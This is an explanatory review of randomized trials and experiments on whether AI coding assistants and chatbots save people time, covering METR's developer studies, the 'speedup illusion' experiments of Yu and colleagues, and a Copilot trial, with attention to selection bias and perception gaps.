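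Even so, he sometimes found the work more engaging with AI. Getting the agent to write repetitive code with as little help as possible became a kind of game, and he preferred it to typing the code himself, though he did not think it was faster. On the tasks without AI, he worked without distractions on code he knew well.

His account also shows how hard it is to learn the effect of AI from one's own tasks. He had estimated 30 minutes for one AI-allowed task and an hour for another, and each took more than four hours. He wondered whether they would have taken even longer without AI, but he had no way to find out. His estimates for no-AI tasks were also wrong. One took 6 minutes when he had expected 20, and another took 90 when he had expected 60. He decided to trust the average over all the programmers more than his impressions of particular tasks. He was only one of the 16 programmers, and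 he wrote his account after learning the result, which may have made the wasted time easier to notice.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only sixteen programmers, which weakens the evidence for a slowdown. METR's standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound just above zero. Lijo repeated the calculation with a method designed for small numbers of participants and got an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. The trial therefore arguably falls just short of strong evidence that AI slowed these programmers down at all. The evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is much stronger, because even a true effect of −0.2% would leave a perception gap of about 20 percentage points.

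Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown, even though more than half of the programmers had never used it. METR found similar slowdowns for people with and without earlier Cursor experience. It also found similar results after leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks that each programmer did. The evidence is weak when all eight are left out, because, going by METR's list of tasks per programmer, only 29 of the 136 AI-allowed tasks remain, and they come from only nine people.

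More practice with AI tools might still help. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours or so of Cursor use, but the one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI. They warn that one person is weak evidence, and that someone who relies on AI for long enough may get slower without it, which would also look like a benefit from AI. The jsdom maintainer had little experience with agents before the trial, but he doubted that this mattered much because he found them easy to learn. He thought running several agents at once was more promising than supervising one, but the trial provides little evidence about that approach.

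METR asked for tasks of two hours or less, and one programmer described his as the usual work "sampled from the small end". This limit could have biased the result in either direction. AI models tend to do better on short, clearly defined tasks, so it may have helped them. But experts also do such tasks quickly, which leaves less time to save. The trial also excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code, so it doesn't measure how AI affects a maintainer's whole working week.

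The complaint that the experiment encouraged people to overuse AI has some basis. Several programmers told METR that they had sometimes used AI unproductively because they were in a study. METR also asked everyone how they had used AI. The slowdown was larger for those who said they had experimented with it or used it as much as possible than for those who said they had used it as they normally would, but the groups were too small for the difference to be clear. Overuse could account for part of the 19% slowdown. It would not explain why programmers thought they were faster, because those who overused AI could still have noticed that it was slowing them down.

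METR also could not hide from the programmers whether they were allowed to use AI. They might have worked harder in one condition or, since they chose the order of their tasks, saved one kind for when they had the most energy. Nobody reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out. Most of the programmers expected AI to help, which would have exaggerated the slowdown if it led them to try harder on the tasks they had to do without AI, or hidden some of the slowdown if it led them to try harder to make the AI succeed.

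A more difficult problem is that a task can grow. METR fixed the list of tasks before assigning them, but a programmer with AI might add extra tests or tidy up nearby code because it seems to take little effort. One said he would not have taken some Python tooling so far without AI. Programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, though a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16) and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. However, programmers who said their tasks had grown with AI had a smaller slowdown than those who said they hadn't. If growing tasks were the main cause, their slowdown should have been larger. METR left the question open, and the possibility that tasks grew is probably the best reason to think that the 19% figure overstates how much AI slowed programmers down.

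### 19% or 24%, and how many tasks AI helped

Lijo went back to METR's public data in October 2026, in an independent preprint that he prepared with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. He first reproduced METR's result, then showed that the same 246 tasks also support a slowdown of 24%. Both figures correct for the slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. The 19% is the average proportional change per task, and the 24% is the change in total hours. (It has nothing to do with the 24% saving that the programmers had forecast.)

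The two figures differ mainly because completion times were more scattered on AI-allowed tasks. After adjusting for the forecasts, the standard deviation of the logarithm of time was 0.66 with AI allowed and 0.60 without. Extra scatter raises an average, because a task can run over by many hours but can't finish in less than no time. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, converting the proportional figure into total hours gives

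$$1.188 \times e^{(0.66^2 - 0.60^2)/2} \approx 1.23,$$

or a 23% slowdown, close to the 24% that Lijo estimated directly. He found little sign that AI's effect depended on how long the programmers had expected a task to take. The larger figure mostly reflects AI making completion times less predictable.

Lijo also finds that METR's data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1% of tasks, even before allowing for the small sample. Four invented tasks show how the range can be this wide when the trial gives a fairly definite average.

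| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI, case A | Minutes with AI, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| 4 | 120 | 130 | 110 |
| Average | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks on which AI saved time | | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In case A, AI adds ten minutes to each of four tasks. In case B, it saves ten minutes on three of the tasks and adds 70 minutes to the fourth. The average slowdown is 11% in both cases.

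In a trial with thousands of tasks like these, a coin flip would decide whether programmers did each one with or without AI. In both case A and case B, the times without AI would be an even mixture of 60, 80, 100 and 120 minutes, and the times with AI would be an even mixture of 70, 90, 110 and 130 minutes. Nobody would do the same task both ways, so the researchers couldn't see whether a task that took 130 minutes with AI would have taken 120 without it or only 60. They would learn the average effect very precisely, but even with more data they couldn't tell case A from case B. To do that, they would need to predict how long each task would have taken in the other condition, and the programmers' forecasts predict this only roughly.

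If METR's programmers were in something like case B, their memories of AI saving time could have been mostly accurate, even though they misjudged its overall effect. A programmer who judged AI by how often it helped would correctly say that it had sped up three tasks out of four, and would be wrong only in assuming that it had therefore saved time overall.

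## METR's second trial, and why it could not give a clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect of AI was changing as the tools improved. Six months later it announced that it did not trust the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more programmers did not want to work without AI, so the trial was probably missing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

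### The design and the estimates

As in the first trial, METR randomly chose for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The 57 programmers, ten from the original trial and 47 new recruits, had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Open-source programmers were also turning to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR paid the programmers $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

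| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. People have misreported the update in both directions. One write-up in April 2026 claimed that METR had found the 19% slowdown again, although both new estimates point towards a time saving. Other posts announced an 18% productivity boost. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects them, pointing out that METR considered the data too compromised to produce a reliable result. The 18% is also a reduction in task time, for only ten people, and would correspond to a 22% increase in speed.

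Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither is firm evidence of a saving. The evidence that something changed between the trials is a little stronger. If the new intervals are 95% intervals, like the original one, the difference between +19% and −18% is about 2.3 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. This rough calculation treats the two results as independent, although ten people contributed to both. It also compares all 16 original programmers with the ten who returned, and those ten may not have been typical of the group. One of the original programmers told METR that they were torn about returning because they really liked using AI.

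### Missing people and missing tasks

METR (2026) found it harder than before to recruit and keep programmers. More programmers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. Those who said this presumably expected the most from AI. If they were even roughly right, the trial was left with programmers whom AI helped less, and its estimate of the time saved is too low.

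Programmers who took part could still hold back tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers METR surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks to do.

| Tasks | Minutes each without AI | Minutes each with AI |
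|---|---|---|
| 8 small fixes in familiar code | 100 | 105 |
| 2 large, repetitive changes | 300 | 100 |

Together, the ten tasks would take 1,400 minutes without AI and 1,040 with it, a fall of 26%. If the programmer submits only the eight small fixes, the trial will show a slowdown of 5%. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks on the list, but the trial can't measure AI's effect on tasks left off it. Collecting thousands more small fixes would make the 5% estimate more precise but no closer to the programmer's true saving of 26%.

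Suppose a second programmer has the same ten tasks and submits them all. Together the two programmers submit 16 small fixes and two large changes, which would take 2,200 minutes without AI and 1,880 with it. The trial would show a fall in time of about 15%, still well below 26%.

METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who held back tasks, not the share of tasks, and nobody knows how many tasks they held back or how long those tasks were. METR thinks selection affected a minority of people and tasks, which would limit the bias. Fifty-seven developers agreed to work without AI for part of the time, so *METR's developer productivity research* goes too far when it says developers now rely on AI so much that they won't work without it. But those who refused may include the most active users of AI, the people METR most wants to learn about.

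Agents also changed which tasks programmers attempted. In its note on task substitution, METR compares "old tasks", which filled a typical day before AI was available, with "new tasks", which fill a typical day afterwards. It argues that AI speeds up old tasks least and new tasks most, and that the gain in value falls between the two speedups.

People who submit only the tasks they are willing to do by hand are probably submitting tasks closer to their old ones. The trial would then tend to miss some of AI's value, even if it perfectly measured how long those tasks took.

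### Unfinished tasks, lower pay and several agents at once

Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of those tasks. Unlike holding tasks back, this happens after the coin flip, so it makes the two groups of tasks less alike. Suppose three no-AI tasks would take 60, 90 and 300 minutes, an average of 150, and three similar tasks take an average of 120 minutes with AI, so AI has saved 20% of the time. If the programmer abandons the 300-minute task, the no-AI average falls to 75 minutes, and AI seems to have increased the time by 60%. Adjusting for forecasts would correct part of this error, but only if the programmer had expected the abandoned task to be long. If programmers instead abandoned quick but boring no-AI tasks, AI would seem to save more time than it did.

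The lower pay probably made both kinds of selection worse. A programmer who values their time at $100 an hour would give up $500 worth of time by doing a task that takes five hours longer without AI. METR would have paid $750 for those five hours in the first trial but only $250 in the second. METR believes that selection increased mainly because programmers expected more from AI, and that the pay cut contributed. Because the pay and the tools changed together, the difference between the two trials' results does not measure progress in AI alone.

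Programmers who ran agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes and the programmer spends 30 of them on another job. If they record all 40 minutes, the trial will understate how much of their time AI saved. If they record only the ten minutes they are sure they spent on the task, they may forget short interruptions to check on the agent, and the trial will overstate the saving. The bias could therefore go in either direction. METR considered the timing unreliable for programmers who used several agents at once, but less damaging overall than the missing people and tasks.

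Finally, some programmers said that the quality of their work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The times understate the benefit of AI if programmers used it to do a more thorough job, and overstate it if they accepted worse code because an agent had written it.

METR concludes that its estimates are likely to be a lower bound on how much AI helped these programmers. That seems reasonable as a judgment about the direction of the bias, but the true effect could still be smaller than the estimates, since both intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%. The original post calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, uses stronger language, saying the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". METR also bases its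 belief that AI was helping more by early 2026 partly on conversations with participants. These conversations are evidence of perceived benefit, which METR's first trial gave good reason to distrust, and METR itself warns that the very high speedups some programmers report can be quite unreliable.

### Did AI help some tasks and programmers more than others?

The argument that selection hid a larger saving assumes that people can tell, at least roughly, where AI will help most. If their expectations were unrelated to the real effect, they would still hold back the tasks where they expected AI to help a lot, but the remaining tasks would give about the right estimate of the saving. METR published the data from the second trial, and in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an analyst outside METR used them to look for differences of this kind.

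The analyst fitted a regression like the one METR used in 2025 and found that AI reduced completion time by 6% across the whole public sample. The analyst then divided the tasks by how much time programmers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would save. AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The first trial showed a similar pattern, with AI doing better on the tasks where programmers had expected the most from it.

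To compare programmers, the analyst used a mixed-effects model, which estimates a typical speed and an effect of AI for each person, but pulls the estimates for people with little data towards the average. The estimated time saving was 7% on average and at most 25% for any one programmer.

The analyst also tried to gauge how much selection might have hidden, by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the programmers were missing:

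1. For programmers like those in the trial, the submitted tasks show a saving of 6%. The missing tasks get an extra 7 percentage points, the difference between 12% and 5%, which makes 13%. The average is 9.5%.
2. The missing programmers all get the saving of the trial's best performer, 25% on submitted tasks and 32% on missing ones. The average is 28.5%.
3. Averaging the two groups gives 19%, close to the 20% that the analyst reports.

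The analyst says that no such calculation can correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing work. The 20% saving is deliberately on the high side and is not the analyst's best guess. The one-hour cutoff needs particular caution. The analyst first used the size of the expected saving directly, got odd results, and then chose the cutoff partly because it produced a bigger contrast. The post does not estimate the uncertainty in its figures, so the difference between 5% and 12% could easily be noise.

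It seems generous to assume that every absent programmer would have matched the most successful of the 57. But cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90% of the time, far more than anything in the calculation, and a few tasks like that could make the true figure much higher than 20%. The analysis makes METR's account of the bias more plausible, but doesn't narrow down how large the bias is.

### What a refusal to work without AI shows

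A programmer who won't work without AI may be right that it saves a lot of time, may wrongly believe that it does, or may find the work more pleasant with it. The comments that METR published mostly mix these reasons. The programmer who wanted to avoid 20-hour tasks described saving time, but also said that doing such a task by hand would be painful. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which is both faster and less tiring.

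METR paid programmers $50 an hour, so a task that took 20 hours without AI would have earned $1,000, and the same task done in two hours with AI would have earned $100. Programmers who held back such tasks gave up the chance to be paid for the extra hours, so they must have valued their time at more than $50 an hour, strongly disliked the work, or both. Their preference for AI was therefore real and worth some money to them, but their estimate of 20 hours could still have been wrong.

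The first trial is a reason not to treat the preference as a measurement of the benefit. More than two-thirds of its participants kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed the group down. Participants had also expected AI to save 24% of their time, but agreed to do about half of their tasks without it for $150 an hour. By late 2025, some programmers would not accept the same arrangement for $50 an hour. Better tools, the lower pay or a stronger habit could explain the refusals. Habit could even create a real time saving, but only by making programmers who rely on agents slower at working by hand.

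Asking people what they would give up to keep AI reveals more than asking a yes-or-no question. METR (2026) included such a hypothetical question in its survey of technical workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Those are large sacrifices, but nobody had to make them, and the answers depend on the same beliefs about AI that a trial is supposed to check. A better test would pay reluctant programmers enough to do a random half of their withheld tasks without AI.

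### METR's alternatives, and a pilot from November 2026

METR listed six ways to continue the research. None of them removes every problem.

| Approach | What it could improve | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people might accept a spell without AI and finish their tasks | A short period may not represent ordinary work |
| Records of real use, such as code changes and agent transcripts | Nobody has to stop using AI | The records do not show how long the work would have taken by hand |
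| Questionnaires combined with time-use studies | They are cheap and can cover heavy users | People still have to imagine working without AI |
| Fixed tasks that METR chooses | Participants cannot hold back the tasks that suit AI | The result depends on which tasks METR picks |
| Tests of what AI agents can do alone | They need no human comparison group using AI | An agent's success rate is not a person's time saving |
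| Randomizing by person, with AI for all tasks or none | Participants have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More people may refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |

METR has since pursued several of these. Besides the survey, it has continued to test agents working alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the key parts of that evidence, and the assessment was not a randomized trial.

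The closest thing to a new trial result is METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. All participants worked on the same problem, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so METR puts the speedup at 8 ÷ 4.4, or about 1.8x.

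This design avoids the main problems of the second trial because participants never have to work without AI and don't choose which tasks to submit. Counting only active human time should also make it easier to deal with agents that run unattended. But the 1.8x comes from one task, in a research note that had less review than METR's full reports, and it measures the advantage of one model over another. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as comparing performance with AI against a "status quo". Once most programmers use AI every day, an older model is arguably a more realistic status quo than no AI. However, comparing two models doesn't measure the benefit of AI over working by hand, so a person could be 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 and still be wrong about how long the job would have taken by hand.

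## Short everyday tasks: savings that people predicted and did not get

In experiments reported in two 2026 papers, people expected AI to save a lot of time on small tasks such as adding numbers or finding a spelling mistake, but on average it saved little or none. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Programming trials are hard to interpret partly because every task is different and programmers can hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand. Small tasks avoid both problems because researchers can choose them, give the same ones to hundreds of people, and time the work with and without AI.

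### One research team and overlapping samples

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu and colleagues tested 1,237 people. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, by the same seven researchers, reports three studies with 2,691 participants.

Adding these samples together to get nearly 4,000 people would be a mistake. The larger paper does not say whether its participants include any of the 1,237, and its total of 2,691 counts some people twice. That total is the sum of 498, 1,601 and 592, but 307 people took part in both halves of the middle study, so there were at most 2,384 different people. The two papers are best treated as one team's evidence on one question. Their main findings are the same. People accurately forecast their times without AI but expected AI to be much faster than it was, and actual times with and without AI did not clearly differ. The figures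 below come from the larger paper.

### The tasks, the chat window and the forecasts

Yu and colleagues wrote 24 tasks in 12 pairs, each with an easier and a harder version. In one pair, the easier task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder one was to add seven numbers. Other pairs involved naming one Olympic medalist or five, summarizing a passage of 50 words or 200, and finding a misspelled word in a sentence or a paragraph. Even the harder versions took less than five minutes by hand.

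To measure the real times, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do four tasks each, either alone or with AI. Those in the AI group had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same page and had to send it at least one message before moving on. Those working alone could not use AI, and the page blocked copying and pasting. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took. About 84 people did each task in each condition.

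A sample of 600 people made the forecasts, and 307 of them were also in the sample that did the tasks. Forecasters read the full description of a task without doing it and said whether they would rather do it alone or with help. They then predicted how much time and effort it would take each way. The help was AI for some forecasters and another person for others.

The researchers threw out wrong and careless answers before comparing times. They discarded 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people with AI. AI may therefore have made the answers slightly better, a benefit that the time comparison does not measure.

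### A predicted saving of 56 seconds and a measured saving of 7.5

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Change in completion time | −56% | −8% |
| Effort alone (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

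The perception gap was 48 seconds, or 48 percentage points. Yu and colleagues call it the *speedup illusion*. If $t_H$ is the average time a task takes a person alone, $t_A$ is the average time with AI, and a hat marks a forecast, the illusion occurs when

$$\hat{t}_H - \hat{t}_A > t_H - t_A.$$

By this definition, people can have the illusion even when AI saves time, as long as they expect it to save more. Here the measured saving was so small that it could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

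Nearly all of the error was in the forecasts of time with AI, which were half the actual time. The forecasts of time without AI were only five seconds too high, a difference that could be due to chance. Before their tasks, METR's programmers also forecast their unaided work fairly well and their AI-assisted work badly.

AI made people slower on the easier versions of the tasks, which took them 60 seconds alone and 70 with AI. The forecasting errors reported in the paper imply that people had expected to take about 69 seconds alone and 31 with AI, a saving of nearly 40 seconds.

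AI clearly saved time on six of the 24 tasks and cost time on five. It did best where people had a lot to write or work through:

- a five-sentence product review (89 seconds saved)
- rewriting a rambling paragraph (81 seconds)
- five other words for "enjoy" (57 seconds)
- summarizing 200 words (37 seconds)
- adding seven numbers (31 seconds)
- summarizing 50 words (23 seconds)

AI slowed people down most when the answer was a word or two. Asking it which color white and black make took 35 seconds longer than answering from memory, and asking it to name an Olympic medalist took 31 seconds longer. Someone who could tell which tasks AI speeds up would do better than someone who always or never used it.

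### Where the missing seconds went

Yu and colleagues divided the time with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the model, and reading and using its response. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and reading and using the response took 38. These add up to about the full 86 seconds, so unless one of the two figures includes waiting time, people spent almost no time waiting and a faster model would have made little difference.

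Preparing the prompt alone took longer than the 43 seconds that forecasters had predicted for the whole task, though people presumably spent some of that time reading the instructions. People copied 41% of prompts from the task description. Those who did this took 66 seconds per task, compared with 102 seconds for those who wrote their own prompts, but 66 seconds is still about 50% longer than the forecast.

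People seem to have pictured the AI answering, which it does almost at once, and forgotten the time their own part of the job would take. If they left out a roughly fixed amount of time, that would explain why their forecasts were too low by similar amounts on the easier tasks (39 seconds) and the harder ones (47 seconds). But this can't be the whole explanation, because the error ranged from 27 seconds on writing tasks to 65 seconds on tasks such as summarizing a passage. It also wasn't tested directly, since nobody asked the forecasters to estimate each step separately.

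### Help from another person

Some forecasters imagined help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. They expected this person to cut the time from 94 seconds to 83, a saving of about 11 seconds, while others expected AI to save 56 seconds. Forecasters expected the person to reduce effort by only 0.12 points, compared with 0.90 for AI.

This comparison suggests that the optimistic forecasts had something to do with AI in particular, because it rules out some more general explanations. People do not seem to believe that any clever helper halves the time a job takes. Nor did they predict a big saving just because the survey asked about working "with help" after working "alone", since both groups answered questions of the same form.

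The 11-second forecast for human help may also be wrong, because nobody timed pairs of participants working together. People may easily imagine explaining a task to a stranger and include that time in their forecast, but not think of a prompt as an explanation that also takes time. This would fit the long prompting times, but the experiment can't confirm it.

The usual errors in judging short durations don't explain the result either. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that people tend to overestimate tasks of less than two minutes and underestimate longer ones, both in advance and from memory. According to *From Origami to Software Development*, a review of research on predicting how long work will take, this pattern may be partly a statistical effect. If it is real, though, people should overestimate tasks of a minute and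 a half. Their forecasts for doing the easier tasks unaided were about nine seconds too long, but their forecasts for working with AI were far too short.

### AI made the tasks easier without making them quicker

As in the smaller paper, people found the work easier with AI, and the reduction in effort was clear on 17 of the 24 tasks. The largest differences, nearly a point each, were in how mentally demanding the task felt and how hard people felt they had to work. AI made less difference to how hurried or how insecure and stressed they felt.

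The forecasters also overestimated how much effort AI would save, but by much less. About two-thirds of the effort saving they expected was real, compared with about an eighth of the time saving. Unlike with time, they correctly predicted how little effort the tasks would take with AI but overestimated how much they would take without it. Yu and colleagues suggest that people often expect unaided work to be more tiring than it is.

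Whether using AI on such tasks is a mistake depends on what the person wants to save. Someone who dislikes mental arithmetic and gets the answer from AI in the same time has still benefited, though timing the task would not show it. People try to avoid effort even when avoiding it saves no time. Aust, Weis and Kunde (2025), in *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading*, had participants compare two shapes by rotating one of them, either in their heads or by turning a knob. The experimenters made the knob stiffer, so that turning it took more force but no more time. They told participants to choose whichever method was fastest and most accurate, but the effort still affected which one they chose.

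The defence is weaker for people who use AI because they think it is quicker. When Yu and colleagues asked participants in their last study why they had or hadn't used AI, both groups often cited speed. Someone who chose AI for speed and got ease instead was still mistaken, even if they don't mind the outcome, and when the task needed only a one-word answer, they also lost half a minute.

Saving effort can have a drawback that appears later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 61% of people with an AI assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers directly. They were then less likely to persist with tasks than people who had asked for hints or had not used the AI. The groups had performed similarly on a test at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so another difference between them might explain the result.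 If the effect is real, task times and ratings of ease would not capture it, because they cover only the task itself.

### Does the ease cause the illusion?

Yu and colleagues suspect that people confuse saving effort with saving time, and they have some indirect evidence. People who said they disliked thinking hard predicted larger time savings from AI. People with a more favorable attitude to AI did not, though we would expect them to if the illusion came from general enthusiasm. The order of the questions also seems to have mattered a little. Forecasters who predicted a task's effort first gave estimates of the time to do it alone that were nine seconds longer than those of forecasters who predicted time first. This difference was only just significant and was one of several comparisons, so it may be a fluke.

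The forecasts and completion times came mostly from different people, so Yu and colleagues could not check whether the people who felt the most relief also misjudged the time most.

Ease and speed can also go together. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025), a study of software developers at SAP, found that moderate use of GitHub Copilot on short set tasks reduced both the time and the workload that developers reported. On these tasks, the developers would have been right to judge speed by ease. On their ordinary working days, however, they reported a higher mental load when they used AI and also felt more productive. They can't have been mistaking ease for speed on those days, since the work did not feel easier, so ease is at most one source of the belief that AI helps.

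### People used AI more than others said they would

In another study, 498 people could choose for each task whether to use the chat window. They used it on 47% of tasks. The forecasters had said they would prefer to use AI on only 33% of the same tasks. The difference was larger on the easier versions, where people used AI on 38% of tasks and the forecast was 20%. Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who faced the task used it. More than a fifth used AI to work out what day is two days after Monday.

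Yu and colleagues conclude that people do not realize how much they use AI, which goes further than their evidence. They compared one group's behavior with what another group said they preferred, not with what people predicted they would do. Someone may prefer to think of a synonym themselves but type the question into the box below when no word comes to mind. The presence of the box probably encouraged this. One participant in a later study explained, "I used AI because it was there." The count of AI users also includes anyone who sent a single message, even to check an answer they already had.

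In this study, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99), probably because people chose AI when they found a task hard. The timing experiment, in which AI reduced effort, is better evidence of AI's effect on effort because only that experiment assigned AI at random.

### After two tasks with AI, people chose it more often

Yu and colleagues tested whether practice eliminates the speedup illusion by assigning 592 people to three groups. The first group had to do two tasks with AI, the second had to do two tasks alone, and the third filled out a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

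People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Those who had started alone did not use AI less than the questionnaire group, so the forced use of AI, on two tasks that together took a few minutes, must have raised the rate.

Those who had started with AI also agreed less strongly that the tasks were faster to do alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues describe this as AI use making the illusion worse. But participants on average still agreed that working alone was faster, so by this stage most of them seem to have judged easy tasks correctly. The question also came after they had chosen, and some may have adjusted their opinion to fit their choice. People who had been made to use AI also had less recent experience of doing such tasks alone to compare it with.

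The researchers warn of a feedback loop in which people overrate AI, use it more, and then overrate it further. The study's findings are consistent with such a loop, but it measured only a single step over a few minutes. The researchers acknowledge that inertia alone could produce the same result, and one participant gave as their reason that they were already using the chatbot.

People showed this kind of inertia before AI chatbots existed. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Benjamin Storm told some people to answer trivia questions using the internet and others to rely on memory. Those who had used the internet were more likely to use it again on a second, easier set of questions, even if they had to get up from a sofa and search on an old, slow iPod. They also gave more accurate answers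 when they searched, so the habit was not obviously bad.

Correcting people's beliefs might reduce their use of AI on tasks where it wastes time, as Yu and colleagues propose, but probably wouldn't end it. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of research on reminders, describes people who set more reminders than they need because they underrate their memory. In one experiment, easy practice and positive feedback made a group overconfident about their memory. They relied on reminders less than before, but still more than was worthwhile. People who know that AI is slower might likewise keep using it to save effort.

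### How far the result extends

The tasks were trivial, and the most likely cause of the error, forgetting the time spent prompting and reading, is harder to apply to long tasks. Roughly 43 forgotten seconds double the time for a task expected to take 43 seconds, but add little to a two-hour job. METR's programmers underestimated the time their AI-assisted tasks took by an average of about 48 minutes each, which would mean forgetting the overhead of nearly 70 prompts per task. Although the errors are similar as percentages, those on long tasks probably have another cause, such as time spent repairing bad output.

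The times also depend on the interface. In a chat window, people have to describe a task they have already read, while a word processor's built-in spelling checker underlines mistakes automatically. On the easy tasks, ten seconds less prompting would have made AI as fast as working alone. Interface details can also affect how much people rely on AI. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Offloading in the Age of AI* (Thum and Papenmeier, 2025), 198 people did arithmetic and relied more on a simulated AI when it typed its answers faster. Yu and colleagues made everyone in the AI group use the chat window, even for 27 + 56, so their average includes many prompts that people would not have written if they had been free to choose.

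All the participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had nothing at stake in the answers, and the researchers did not test whether stronger incentives would change how long people took or how often they used AI. One participant used AI because they were anxious about getting an answer wrong in a study, a reason that might not apply at home.

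These experiments measured the speedup illusion only in people's predictions. Yu and colleagues timed people who used AI but did not ask them afterwards how much time they thought it had saved. METR's programmers still believed after their work that AI had saved them time, but they were recalling weeks of long tasks. Someone who has just spent over a minute getting a chatbot to name a color may well notice that it was slow.

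## Trials in which AI saved time, and how well users judged the saving

The programmers in METR's study and the people in Yu and colleagues' experiments overrated AI on work where it saved little or no time. When AI saves a lot of time, users may underrate it. In a 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot, programmers who had the tool finished a job in less than half the time others needed, but guessed that it had helped them much less than it did.

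### Copilot users who guessed too low

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment they ran just before Copilot's general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript, a program that reads a request for a file and returns the file or an error code. They randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot, which suggested lines and whole functions as the programmer typed. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web. The researchers timed each participant from receiving the starting files to first passing all 12 automated tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

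Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which make Copilot, but the tests and automatic timestamps left little room for their opinions to affect the result.

Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated how much faster the tool had made them. The other group watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated how much it would have helped. The estimates averaged 35% in both groups.

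Peng and colleagues compare participants' 35% estimate directly with the measured 56% and conclude that users underestimated the benefit. The two numbers may not be in the same unit, because the survey asked about a gain in speed or productivity, while the 56% is a reduction in time. Someone who is 35% faster takes 26% less time. The perception gap is therefore −21 percentage points if participants meant time and −30 if they meant speed, so their estimate was too low in either case.

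This evidence is weaker than METR's evidence of overestimation. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time runs from 21% to 89%, which includes both 26% and 35%. The users' average estimate could therefore have been about right, and the measured saving too high by chance because the sample was small. METR's programmers overestimated the benefit even if the true effect was at the favourable end of METR's confidence interval.

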